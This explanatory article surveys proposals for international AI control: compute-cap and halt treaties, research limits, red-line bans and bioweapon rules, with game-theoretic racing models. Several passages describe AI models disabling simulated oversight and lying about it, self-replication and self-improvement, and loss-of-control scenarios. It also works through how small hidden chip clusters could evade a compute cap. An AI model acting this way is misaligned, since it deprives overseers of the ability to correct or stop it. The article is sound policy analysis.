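# International treaties, bans on dangerous AI uses, and safety certification as responses to existential risk from AI

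## Why AI risk is treated as an international problem

Proposals for the international control of artificial intelligence (AI) respond to the fear that future AI systems could kill everyone or permanently deprive humanity of control over its future. Some researchers, government officials and heads of AI companies share this fear, and many of them also argue that no country can remove the danger alone. Proposed measures include treaties to cap or halt AI development, bans on particular uses, safety standards with outside certification, and agreements to share information about risks. Experts disagree about how large the danger is, and people who agree on that often disagree about what to do.

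The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth (here, humanity) or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The definition excludes a conventional world war, and even a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either. Bostrom drew two conclusions that still shape the debate. People cannot manage such risks by trial and error, because humanity may not recover from the first error. Reducing them is also a global public good that benefits even countries that contribute nothing, so each country has a reason to leave the effort to others.

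### The basic terms

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, though several companies say they intend to. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of tasks) that is among the most capable at the time. A model that counted as frontier two years ago may be ordinary today.

Developers produce such models by training, an automated process that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for instance, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).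 Compute is an imperfect guide to danger because algorithms improve each year, so the same number of operations can produce a more capable model. Policy proposals still often focus on compute because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which outsiders have some hope of finding and counting.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, uses the term only for cases where regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. A chatbot that insults a user would not count, because its developer can still switch it off.

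### Why some experts expect catastrophe and others do not

The argument for expecting catastrophe starts with how AI models are trained. Programmers do not write a model's behaviour line by line, and Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want superintelligence development halted, stress that nobody can set a model's goals directly in its weights. A model may therefore end up pursuing something its developers never intended, which researchers call misalignment. This is usually a nuisance in today's models, but it could be fatal in a system more capable than its overseers, either because the system treats humans as an obstacle or because human survival plays no part in its goals. Scher and colleagues add that AI may soon automate AI research, which would leave little time to notice and fix mistakes.

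Bengio and colleagues note that loss of control would require three conditions to hold at once. AI systems must be capable enough to undermine human control, they must have a propensity to do so, and people must deploy them with enough access to do harm. Sceptics deny at least one of these. Some think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, and others think monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. The evidence so far can support either view. In laboratory tests, models have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it, but usually the behaviour was crude or the researchers detected it. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that existing systems could not yet operate autonomously for long enough to cause loss of control. More capable models have come out since, so that judgement may no longer hold.

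In a 2023 poll of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The same year, hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

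The most detailed recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers a broader class of harm. In this project, led from MIT and the University of Queensland, Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. The 24 risk categories came from an MIT database that had sorted 1,725 documented risks. They include discrimination, privacy, misinformation, misuse, overreliance, economic harm and failures of the AI systems themselves. For each category in their own field, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to 2030.

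"Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy or privacy. If governments and companies carried on as they were, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 categories at least a 10% chance of reaching that level. Dangerous AI capabilities had the highest estimate at 21.5%, while weapons and cyberattacks were at 21.0%. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that pushes developers to release unsafe systems, were at 16.6%. When the experts assumed "pragmatic" and cost-effective countermeasures, five categories stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

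A loss of $100 billion is far less severe than extinction, so the survey is evidence about catastrophe in general and only indirectly about existential risk. Saeri and colleagues cite an earlier forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. They also warn that their volunteers may be more worried than AI experts at large, that 79% came from Europe or North America, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do. The survey still supports the claim that a large and varied group of specialists regards the racing itself as a source of danger.

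### Racing and restraint between two states

The international problem also begins with racing. A developer that slows down to make its system safer loses ground to its competitors, while the safety benefits everyone. A government can correct this at home by putting every domestic company under the same rule, but it cannot do the same for companies abroad. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the survey, gives the example of dangerous capabilities, which may still put the world at risk if one country regulates them and others do not. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

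In a simple example with invented numbers, two states, A and B, each choose between racing to superintelligence and holding back. A values winning the race at 100, mutual restraint at 60 and catastrophe at 0. If B holds back and racing has a probability p of ending in catastrophe, A can expect 100(1 − p) from racing and 60 from restraint. A does better by holding back only if p is above 40%, which is far higher than most of the estimates above.

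But valuing catastrophe at 0 makes the end of the country no worse than failing to win the prize. Suppose A values catastrophe at −1000 instead. Racing is now worth 100(1 − p) − 1000p, or 100 − 1100p, which drops below 60 once p passes 40/1100, about 3.6%. Changing only how bad A thinks disaster would be has cut the probability of disaster needed to justify restraint by a factor of eleven.

So far B has been holding back. If B races, A needs a value for coming second, say 10. Suppose also that one racing state brings a 5% chance of catastrophe, that two bring 7% because each cuts corners to stay ahead, and that two racers are equally likely to win. The value to A of each combination is then:

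| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 60 | −40.5 |
| **A races** | 45 | −19 |

The lower right figure, for example, is the average of winning and coming second (55) times the 93% chance of avoiding catastrophe, minus 1000 times the 7% chance of catastrophe. B faces the same numbers with the roles swapped.

Both states like mutual restraint best. But if A expects B to race, A does better by racing too, since racing gives it −19 and holding back gives it −40.5. There are therefore two stable outcomes: both states hold back, or both race. If both race, each is unhappy with the result but would do even worse by stopping alone. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, defecting is the best choice whatever the other side does. If catastrophe is valued at 0, the same example becomes a prisoner's dilemma,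 and A races even if it knows B will hold back.

In the trust dilemma, A's best choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to hold back. With these numbers, A should hold back if it puts that chance above about 59%, and race if it puts it lower. An agreement can therefore matter without changing any payoffs, if it changes A's belief about B. This is the case for assurance, and it is why so much of the literature on AI treaties deals with verification, the methods parties use to check that others are keeping an agreement.

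Whether states really face these payoffs is contested. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that they do, because a race for superintelligence endangers the winner as well as the loser. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which deals with artificial general intelligence (AI at about human level across cognitive tasks), ranks the payoffs in the same order. The opposing view is that supremacy is worth so much, or catastrophe is so unlikely, that a state which stops just gives its rival the lead.

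Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a fuller model in which either view can be right. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, but not all the results support that cause. The team assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, then varies how severe the catastrophe would be, how far one state leads, how much the winner gains and how uncertain the technology is. When states are closely matched and fear losing more than they fear catastrophe, both race. When the catastrophe is severe enough, both pause without needing a promise from the other. A trust dilemma lies between these cases. In the model, the leading state may also pause out of caution while the one behind races to overtake it. The example with A and B cannot show this because it treats the two as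 equals. Roussel and colleagues concede that the scope for a moratorium looks limited at present, but they think it is growing as governments and the public take the risk more seriously.

The example also leaves out that real competitors choose repeatedly and watch each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leader's capability runs ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. The paper compares two patterns, racing and keeping pace with safety research. If the risk of disaster is low, only racing is stable. If it is high, racing is not stable, and the companies can keep pace with safety research without a government ordering them to. For risks in the middle, both patterns are stable. Restraint is harder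 to sustain when a company can hide its newest systems for a while, because a cheater then gains a larger lead before its rival can react. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might carry over to the United States and China.

The example also assumes that both states know p and agree on it. A government that puts p at 2% and one that puts it at 10% fall on opposite sides of the 3.6% threshold, and they could disagree in good faith indefinitely. The example treats restraint as perfectly safe, although a third country might keep racing. Scher and colleagues guess that a pact between the United States and China without wider enforcement would last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. The single figure of 60 also doesn't show what would be lost through restraint, including medical and economic benefits that arrive late or never.

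### Four kinds of tool

The proposals apply at different stages of an AI system's life: collecting data, training, further refinement, building the model into a product, releasing it and monitoring it in use. They use some terms from product safety, where a standard is a published specification of what a product, process or organisation must satisfy, and certification is an independent body's formal statement that a standard has been met. A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that is to be prohibited whatever its benefits.

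| Tool | What it binds | Whom it binds | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty limiting development | How much training, which research, or who may hold large stocks of chips | States, which then bind companies by national law | Before and during training |
| Ban on a use (red line) | A particular application or behaviour, however capable the model | Developers, businesses and public bodies that use AI, including armed forces if the ban covers them | Mostly release and use |
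| Standard with certification | How a developer tests, secures and manages its systems | Companies that seek a certificate, or need one by law or contract | Development, release and later audits |
| Information sharing | What others must learn about risks, test results and accidents | Companies towards governments, and governments towards each other | Any stage, especially testing and use |

In practice these measures overlap. A treaty could oblige its members to ban a use of AI or to recognise each other's certificates, and all of the measures need some flow of information to work. They differ most in what they can do about superintelligence. A limit on training could stop a dangerous system from being built. A ban on using AI to launch nuclear weapons, for example, removes one route to disaster but doesn't limit the system's other abilities. Certification lets development continue under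 conditions, so its value depends on whether anyone knows how to test for the danger.

### Binding law and voluntary commitments

Any of the four can be binding or voluntary. A treaty creates legal duties only for the states that consent to it, usually by ratification. It reaches companies through the laws those states pass. Legislation can also bind companies without a treaty. The European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53, for example, both place duties on developers of the most capable models. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that its maker may withdraw. Withdrawing it damages the maker's reputation and perhaps loses it customers, but normally brings no legal penalty.

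Most governance of frontier AI is voluntary. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. In these documents, developers describe the precautions they will take if their models reach certain capability levels. A few jurisdictions have begun to make such practices legal requirements, but governments often leave them voluntary. For example, TechTarget reported that a US executive order set up early government access to new models without requiring developers to participate.

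Binding and voluntary measures overlap. Companies choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but the code sets out ways to meet duties that the AI Act imposes on them anyway. A voluntary standard can also become binding in practice when a law refers to it, or when insurers and large customers insist on it. Legal force, however, does not guarantee compliance. State A in the example needs to believe that B is more likely than not to hold back, and B's signature on a treaty gives A little reason to believe this if B could break the treaty unseen or without consequences. A voluntary promise that outsiders can check might reassure A more.

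## Treaties that limit or halt AI development

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. More than 70,000 people have signed, including some of the most cited AI researchers. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, five of the signatories were Nobel laureates. The political figures who signed ranged from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

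The statement sets no threshold and doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree. *New Statement Calls for Not Building Superintelligence*, a commentary, interprets the statement as covering any action with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. Under that interpretation, most current training could continue. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) present their draft treaty as a practical form of the same prohibition. However, it would forbid new training at a scale that 50 to 100 models had already exceeded by mid-2025, so someone could sign the statement in good faith and still reject the treaty.

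### ControlAI's case for a ban

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that only an international ban would be enough. He says engineers do not understand the systems they train. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside a model. Capabilities are improving much faster than that understanding, and Miotti sees no technical solution in sight. Even if someone found one, he argues, nothing would stop another company or country from building a superintelligence without it.

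Miotti thinks governments could enforce a ban for now because the industry is concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds, and Nvidia designs most of them. But improvements in algorithms and chips could, within a few years, put superintelligence within reach of groups too small to monitor. Miotti therefore wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then seek an international agreement.

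In September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for "pacing" AI development, Miotti replied in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. That claim is too strong, because extra time helps if safety researchers can use it, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where companies keep pace with safety research. Extra time is useless only if no amount of research would help, and in that case a ban could never safely end either.

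ControlAI's draft bill would prohibit only superintelligence, which is hard to recognise before it exists. Scher and colleagues define it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability nobody can safely test for. Treaty drafts therefore regulate something measurable beforehand, usually the compute used for training.

### What the drafts would prohibit

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti 2023), written with Akash Wasil, sets out an early version of such a treaty. Members would prohibit any AI system above 10²⁴ FLOP, whether civilian or military. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, they would regulate developers through measures such as outside audits and security requirements. They would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits, which Miotti and Wasil expect to fall as algorithms improve. Members would also have to practise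 stopping a training run in an emergency and negotiate in good faith over an agency to enforce the treaty.

The treaty's ban covers possession and use as well as development. Read literally, it would have obliged members to switch off GPT-4, then the best model on the market, which had taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its own later agreement. The treaty also counts only 32-bit operations, although developers do most of their training in shorter number formats that are faster and less exact. A company could argue that such a run used hardly any FLOP. Scher and colleagues close this gap by counting operations in two ways and using the higher total.

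In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and recommended a conditional treaty, under which development continues unless a particular model looks too dangerous. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in Britain, Japan and several other countries, would set a compute threshold. They would examine each model above it during development, with access to its internal workings, and accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk of misuse or loss of control, states would have to make the developer pause.

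The proposal describes the burden of proof in two ways. It says that the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but also that a pause follows if they determine that it does. When tests are inconclusive, the developer has to stop under the first rule but may continue under the second. Inconclusive tests will be common, since Scholefield and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to make tests reliable or complete. For example, a model that can't answer questions about biology is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that can answer them isn't necessarily dangerous, because a novice needs much more than answers.

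The institutes are also national bodies, and each may be able to fully examine only the models made in its own country, so the others would have to accept its verdict. China had no official national institute when the proposal appeared; several organisations shared the role. The proposal does not specify what happens if the American institute clears an American model that other institutes consider dangerous.

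The drafts that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set the threshold for regulation anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. This ten-thousandfold spread reflects how little anyone knows about how much compute makes a model dangerous. Scher and colleagues respond to the same uncertainty by proposing that large-scale training stop everywhere and resume only when the leading states agree that it is safe.

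| | Miotti, compute cap (2023) | Scholefield and colleagues, conditional treaty (2025) | Scher and colleagues, halt (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited from the start** | Systems above 10²⁴ FLOP; human-level AI and superintelligence of any size | Nothing | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; further training of existing models above 10²³; superintelligence |
| **Allowed under supervision** | 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Everything above a threshold still to be chosen | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP |
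| **Who decides on a given model** | National regulators | AI safety institutes | American and Chinese inspectors |
| **Limits on research** | None | None | Yes |
| **What ends the halt or pause** | An international agency has compelling evidence that it can build such AI safely | Not specified | Consent of the United States and China |

### The agreement for a full halt

Scher and colleagues released their agreement in November 2025, and it appeared in the proceedings of an AI safety conference in July 2026. Its first article forbids members to develop superintelligence by any means. Since nobody can tell in advance which step would produce superintelligence, the agreement treats any unauthorised development beyond its training limits as an attempt to build it.

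A developer planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to report its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the site. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and the agreement's technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. That body could also permit larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. Runs below 10²² FLOP would not need permission.

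Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that much hardware. Members would have 120 days to bring larger clusters under inspection, either by monitoring them in place or by moving them. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models, so the current version of ChatGPT, for example, would stay available.

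An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern by consensus. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. An earlier version, MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had a more conventional design. It created an international agency with a 15-state council that included the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and decided most questions by majority. It also allowed a mid-sized training run to go ahead if the agency had not replied within 30 days, but the later version removed this default approval.

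The two-member council gives control to the states that could most easily break a halt. A university in Brazil would need approval from both the United States and China to train a fairly modest model, under rules on which Brazil had no vote. Scher and colleagues point out that requiring consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. But it also lets either government block a permanent tightening, and the limits become less effective as algorithms improve unless they are tightened.

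Scher and colleagues sketch a sequence of steps toward the full agreement, because they do not expect governments to sign it all at once. In it, the United States and China begin by promising not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals, and they start to track their chips. Later they exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and warn each other of large training runs. They then negotiate limits and test ways of checking them before the full agreement takes effect. Finally, researchers use the time gained for alignment research, and eventually the world builds superintelligence safely.

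This gradual route is hard to reconcile with the argument for acting soon. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend held and the early stages took three years, a training run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit would then achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, which is above the level at which the EU AI Act begins to treat a model as a systemic risk.

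The halt has no end date. In the explanatory text, Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it when alignment research has a years-long record of solving its problems and experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project that the whole world can monitor. They add that governments might set other conditions, for instance on unemployment. The articles themselves require the council's consensus for any amendment, so either member could prolong the halt indefinitely.

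It is also unclear what evidence could satisfy the experts. Researchers would build their track record on models within the limits, but Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only at advanced capability levels. Success on the weaker models might therefore prove little, and the experts would have to rely on theory or let someone carefully exceed the limits.

### From limiting compute to limiting research

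Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea. They include these restrictions because a limit on compute becomes less effective over time, as a worked example shows.

Up to 16 H100s may stay unmonitored. If each performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed and training uses half of this, together they perform 8 × 10¹⁵ a second. They would reach 10²² FLOP, where supervision begins, in 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks, and the prohibited 10²⁴ in about four years. Scher and colleagues calculate 7.3 days and two years because they assume a shorter number format that doubles the speed. Either way, few people would run a secret cluster for years to obtain a model no better than those already in circulation.

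If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the compute needed falls by a factor of 81 (3⁴) after four years, so about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP achieves what took 10²⁴ at the start. The same 16 chips could then complete the training run in 18 days. Someone who wanted to cheat sooner could wait 16 months for better algorithms and then train for 11 months, finishing in a little over two years.

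Lowering the limits every year, as planned in the 2023 draft, would keep the same capability out of reach only if the unmonitored allowance fell from 16 H100s to a fifth of one over four years. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a fifth of one is roughly a home computer. Governments would then have to monitor private homes or give up on the limit, which is why Scher and colleagues want to slow algorithmic progress itself.

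Their agreement restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on methods of training across scattered sites and on better AI chips. A division of the technical body would classify this research as controlled or prohibited. It would monitor controlled research, while members could not conduct prohibited research or help others with it, even by funding, teaching or publishing it. Work on applications such as medical diagnosis and climate modelling would stay unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities. The approved list of training techniques is also meant to limit gains in training efficiency. Without it, a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve in four years what takes 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP now.

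Whether a halt needs research limits depends mostly on how long it has to last. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP to leave a margin; they don't think that amount is dangerous with 2025 algorithms. Suppose, purely for illustration, that superintelligence would take 10²⁷ FLOP with present algorithms. Sixteen chips perform about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, 4,000 times too little. If better algorithms cut the compute required to a third each year, sixteen chips would be enough after seven and a half years. If the true requirement is a hundred times higher, that adds only about four years. So a five-year pause might not need research limits, but a halt of several decades would. Even the short pause would depend on nobody hiding a much larger cluster, since 1,000 chips would be enough in under four years.

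The threefold rate may be too high for a world with a halt, because it comes from a period when companies could test new ideas on ever larger clusters. Researchers confined to small runs would probably discover less, and they could not check whether an idea that helps a small model also helps a large one. A compute limit therefore slows research even without a separate ban on it, though nobody knows by how much.

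But progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of average progress, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. A very different approach to AI might need so little compute from the start that limits on chips would hardly help.

A research ban could slow AI progress even if some research continued. If it reduced the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold, a hundredfold gain would take about eleven years instead of four. But to keep the total gain under a hundredfold during a thirty-year halt, progress would have to stay below roughly 17% a year. It seems unlikely that governments could hold back new ideas that tightly for so long.

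They would also have to decide which ideas to hold back. Researchers at Google developed the transformer for machine translation, which seems to be the kind of specific application the agreement would encourage. Scher and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that few people are involved. The top AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But they concede that work on a different kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

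AI models can also do AI research. The agreement lets existing models keep running because in August 2025 they did not obviously seem able to contribute much to that research. In June 2026, Miotti wrote that the leading companies were cutting humans out of AI development. A halt that began now would have to control what people ask existing models to do. Scher and colleagues expect that to be more intrusive and harder to verify than checking for new training.

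Another objection is that such a ban would damage science in general. Scher and colleagues reply that the damage outside AI could be negligible, and cite precedents. Since 1946, American law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret by default, even when private researchers produce it. But the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional, and AI research is a far larger and more open field than weapons design. In 1975, biologists agreed among themselves not to carry out some dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. This example is more encouraging, but those biologists feared the experiments they gave up, whereas many AI researchers do not fear the work a ban would stop.

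### Objections to a halt

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti in the same magazine, argues that a ban would forfeit protection against other disasters, since an AI that could design a deadly virus could also design a vaccine against it, or help to deal with climate change or a collapse of food supplies. Scher and colleagues accept that a halt gives up useful capabilities and imposes costs on industry and financial markets, but answer that existing models would stay in use and that the agreement exempts specialised systems. They also doubt that defences would always keep up, since an attack can be cheaper than the defence against it, or come first. The exemptions meet only part of the objection, because they would allow an AI built specifically to design vaccines but not a better general-purpose model that could also design them. A halt would only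 delay most of the other benefits, but people who died in the meantime would not receive them.

The agreement could also enable authoritarian abuse, because it concentrates chips in known places and would have governments start tracking researchers immediately. Scher and colleagues suggest safeguards such as narrow legal powers and multilateral control. Their main reply is that the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology ever built. This reply is in tension with their case for a halt. Superintelligence can make its owners all-powerful only if they can control it, and the argument for a halt is that they probably couldn't. The reply is more persuasive to someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy, but that person has less reason to want a halt.

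Scher and colleagues argue against waiting to pause until the danger is clearer, which many people would prefer, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. By then there will also be more chips to find, and perhaps secret sites. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, also wants governments to act without "waiting for another warning shot".

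The conditional treaty is in effect an organised way of pausing later. It sacrifices much less if the danger turns out to be small, but it works only if tests can detect the danger while a pause can still contain it. Scholefield and colleagues suspect that the public may respond only to concrete harm, which is one reason they want companies to report incidents. If the first unmistakable incident is irreversible, that response will come too late. Anyone who expects smaller accidents first has good reason to prefer the conditional treaty.

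Another alternative is to have AI systems do the alignment research, which might make a short pause sufficient. OpenAI set up a team with this aim and later disbanded it, and automated alignment research is a key focus of one of Anthropic's teams. Scher and colleagues argue that early human-level systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. Developers would also need to trust these systems, or at least get honest work out of them through supervision. These are good reasons not to rely entirely on the plan, but they don't show that it would fail. The agreement would allow a modest version of it, since researchers could use existing models for alignment research during the halt. The more capable those models are when the halt begins, the less the halt would limit this research.

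Scher and colleagues set the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP just below the frontier of August 2025 because better algorithms would let developers do more with the same compute. The limit may look needlessly low, since many existing models have passed it without causing a catastrophe, but its allowance for better algorithms is shrinking. If algorithmic efficiency has kept tripling each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2026 can achieve what took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in August 2025, which is roughly the scale of DeepSeek-R1.

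A treaty also cannot recall a model once its developer has published the weights, because anyone with a copy can run it. Scher and colleagues accept this and try to prevent large improvements by limiting further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. The 16 H100s in the example would reach that figure in about five months. A small hidden cluster could therefore break this limit much more easily than the main limit, and it would start from a far better model. The limit does not cover techniques that leave the weights unchanged, such as better prompting. The technical body could only keep testing old models to see what people had learned to do with them using such techniques.

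## Bans on particular uses of AI

A halt to training would leave existing models available, and people could still use them to do harm. A ban on a use addresses that harm by forbidding a particular act, regardless of how much compute went into the model, while leaving the model's other uses legal.

A complete ban has five parts: the forbidden act, the people or organisations it binds, the evidence that would show a breach, the exceptions and the penalty. A speed limit, for example, forbids drivers to exceed 50 km/h, with radar readings as evidence, an exemption for ambulances and a fine for offenders. Most of the international red lines proposed for AI so far specify little beyond the forbidden act.

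### Uses and behaviours

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a declaration that campaigners launched at the United Nations in September 2025, separates bans on uses from bans on behaviours. A use is something people do with AI, such as giving it authority to launch nuclear weapons, putting it in weapons that kill without meaningful human control, or using it for mass surveillance. A behaviour is something the system itself does or could do, such as copying or significantly improving itself without explicit human authorisation.

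A use ban applies to whoever uses the system, while a behaviour ban applies mainly to the developer, who has to find out what a system could do before it does it. Breaking a use ban may leave traces, because someone gave an order, sold a product or bought equipment. Some harms could fall under either kind of ban. For example, the declaration lists help with weapons of mass destruction as a behaviour, although a person has to ask for the help and act on it.

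Behaviour bans are hard to word. The example about self-improvement covers only self-improvement that no human has authorised, so a company could comply while letting its models design their own successors, even if its staff no longer understood the results. Another example would forbid developing any system that people can't shut down immediately once they have lost control of it. Nobody can shut down every copy of a model whose weights are public, so a strict reading might rule out publishing the weights of any advanced model. China would probably object. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, its ambassador urged countries to promote open-source models, according to Business Standard's *For humanity's sake, please control the AI we created*.

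### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations had signed the declaration when it appeared, according to the OECD. The list has since grown to more than 300 people and 90 organisations, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award (computer science's highest honour) and 11 former heads of state and ministers. The signatories urge governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

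The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* endorses no particular red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This helps explain why OpenAI's chief scientist, the Chinese developer Z.ai and the campaign group PauseAI could all sign it. A signature is therefore weak evidence of which ban the signatory would accept. To enforce red lines, the organisers suggest a treaty, national regulators that license and audit advanced systems, and an international technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

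They hoped that by the end of 2026 the UN General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or that willing governments would launch them with a joint statement. Either would only begin work on the agreement that the declaration calls for by the same date. By early December 2026, governments had not reached that agreement. The closest they had come was a September statement in which 20 countries, including Canada, Germany and South Africa, asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" to set standards and enable verification (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). On the same day, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI.

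The organisers also report that participants in six workshops across five countries independently identified the same six areas of unacceptable risk: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This is weak evidence of agreement because all six areas match examples in the campaign's own material, which people at a workshop on red lines had probably read. Naming an area is also much easier than drafting a rule for it.

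### A ban on AI help with biological weapons

Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the UN Security Council in September 2026 to start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states from developing or possessing such weapons, but it places no duties on AI developers.

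Bans on particular uses are hard to apply to a general-purpose model that also serves vaccine research. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which bans AI systems that produce sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent, is a useful template. It addresses a similar problem, since most people who use an image generator want something harmless.

A ban first has to define the forbidden act. A ban on all AI help with dangerous viruses would also stop vaccine work, because vaccine researchers need to know how a virus evades the immune system, and so might someone building a weapon. The EU's AI Act handles this kind of problem by setting different rules for users and providers. A user breaks the rules only by using the system for the forbidden purpose. A provider breaks them by releasing a system intended for that purpose, or one that lacks adequate safeguards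 and for which the forbidden output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) notes that capability alone doesn't trigger the ban. If the same rules applied to biology, the vaccine researcher and a developer with adequate safeguards would both be acting legally.

The rule would have to bind users, developers and governments, and the template suits some of them better than others. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can refuse requests and close accounts, but it loses that control if it publishes the weights, and people can then retrain the model to remove its refusals. The EU law holds a provider responsible only for outputs that users can get without "significant technical modification", so the provider might not be responsible for what a retrained model produces. That may be tolerable for images,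 but it would be a serious gap in a rule meant to prevent pandemics.

Bans are even harder to enforce against governments. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks reviewed Anthropic's findings before their release and thought they included examples of state-sponsored weapons developers using leading AI models. A national law does little against a programme run by the country's own government. This is the main reason to want a treaty, though a treaty would still depend on other states finding out about the programme.

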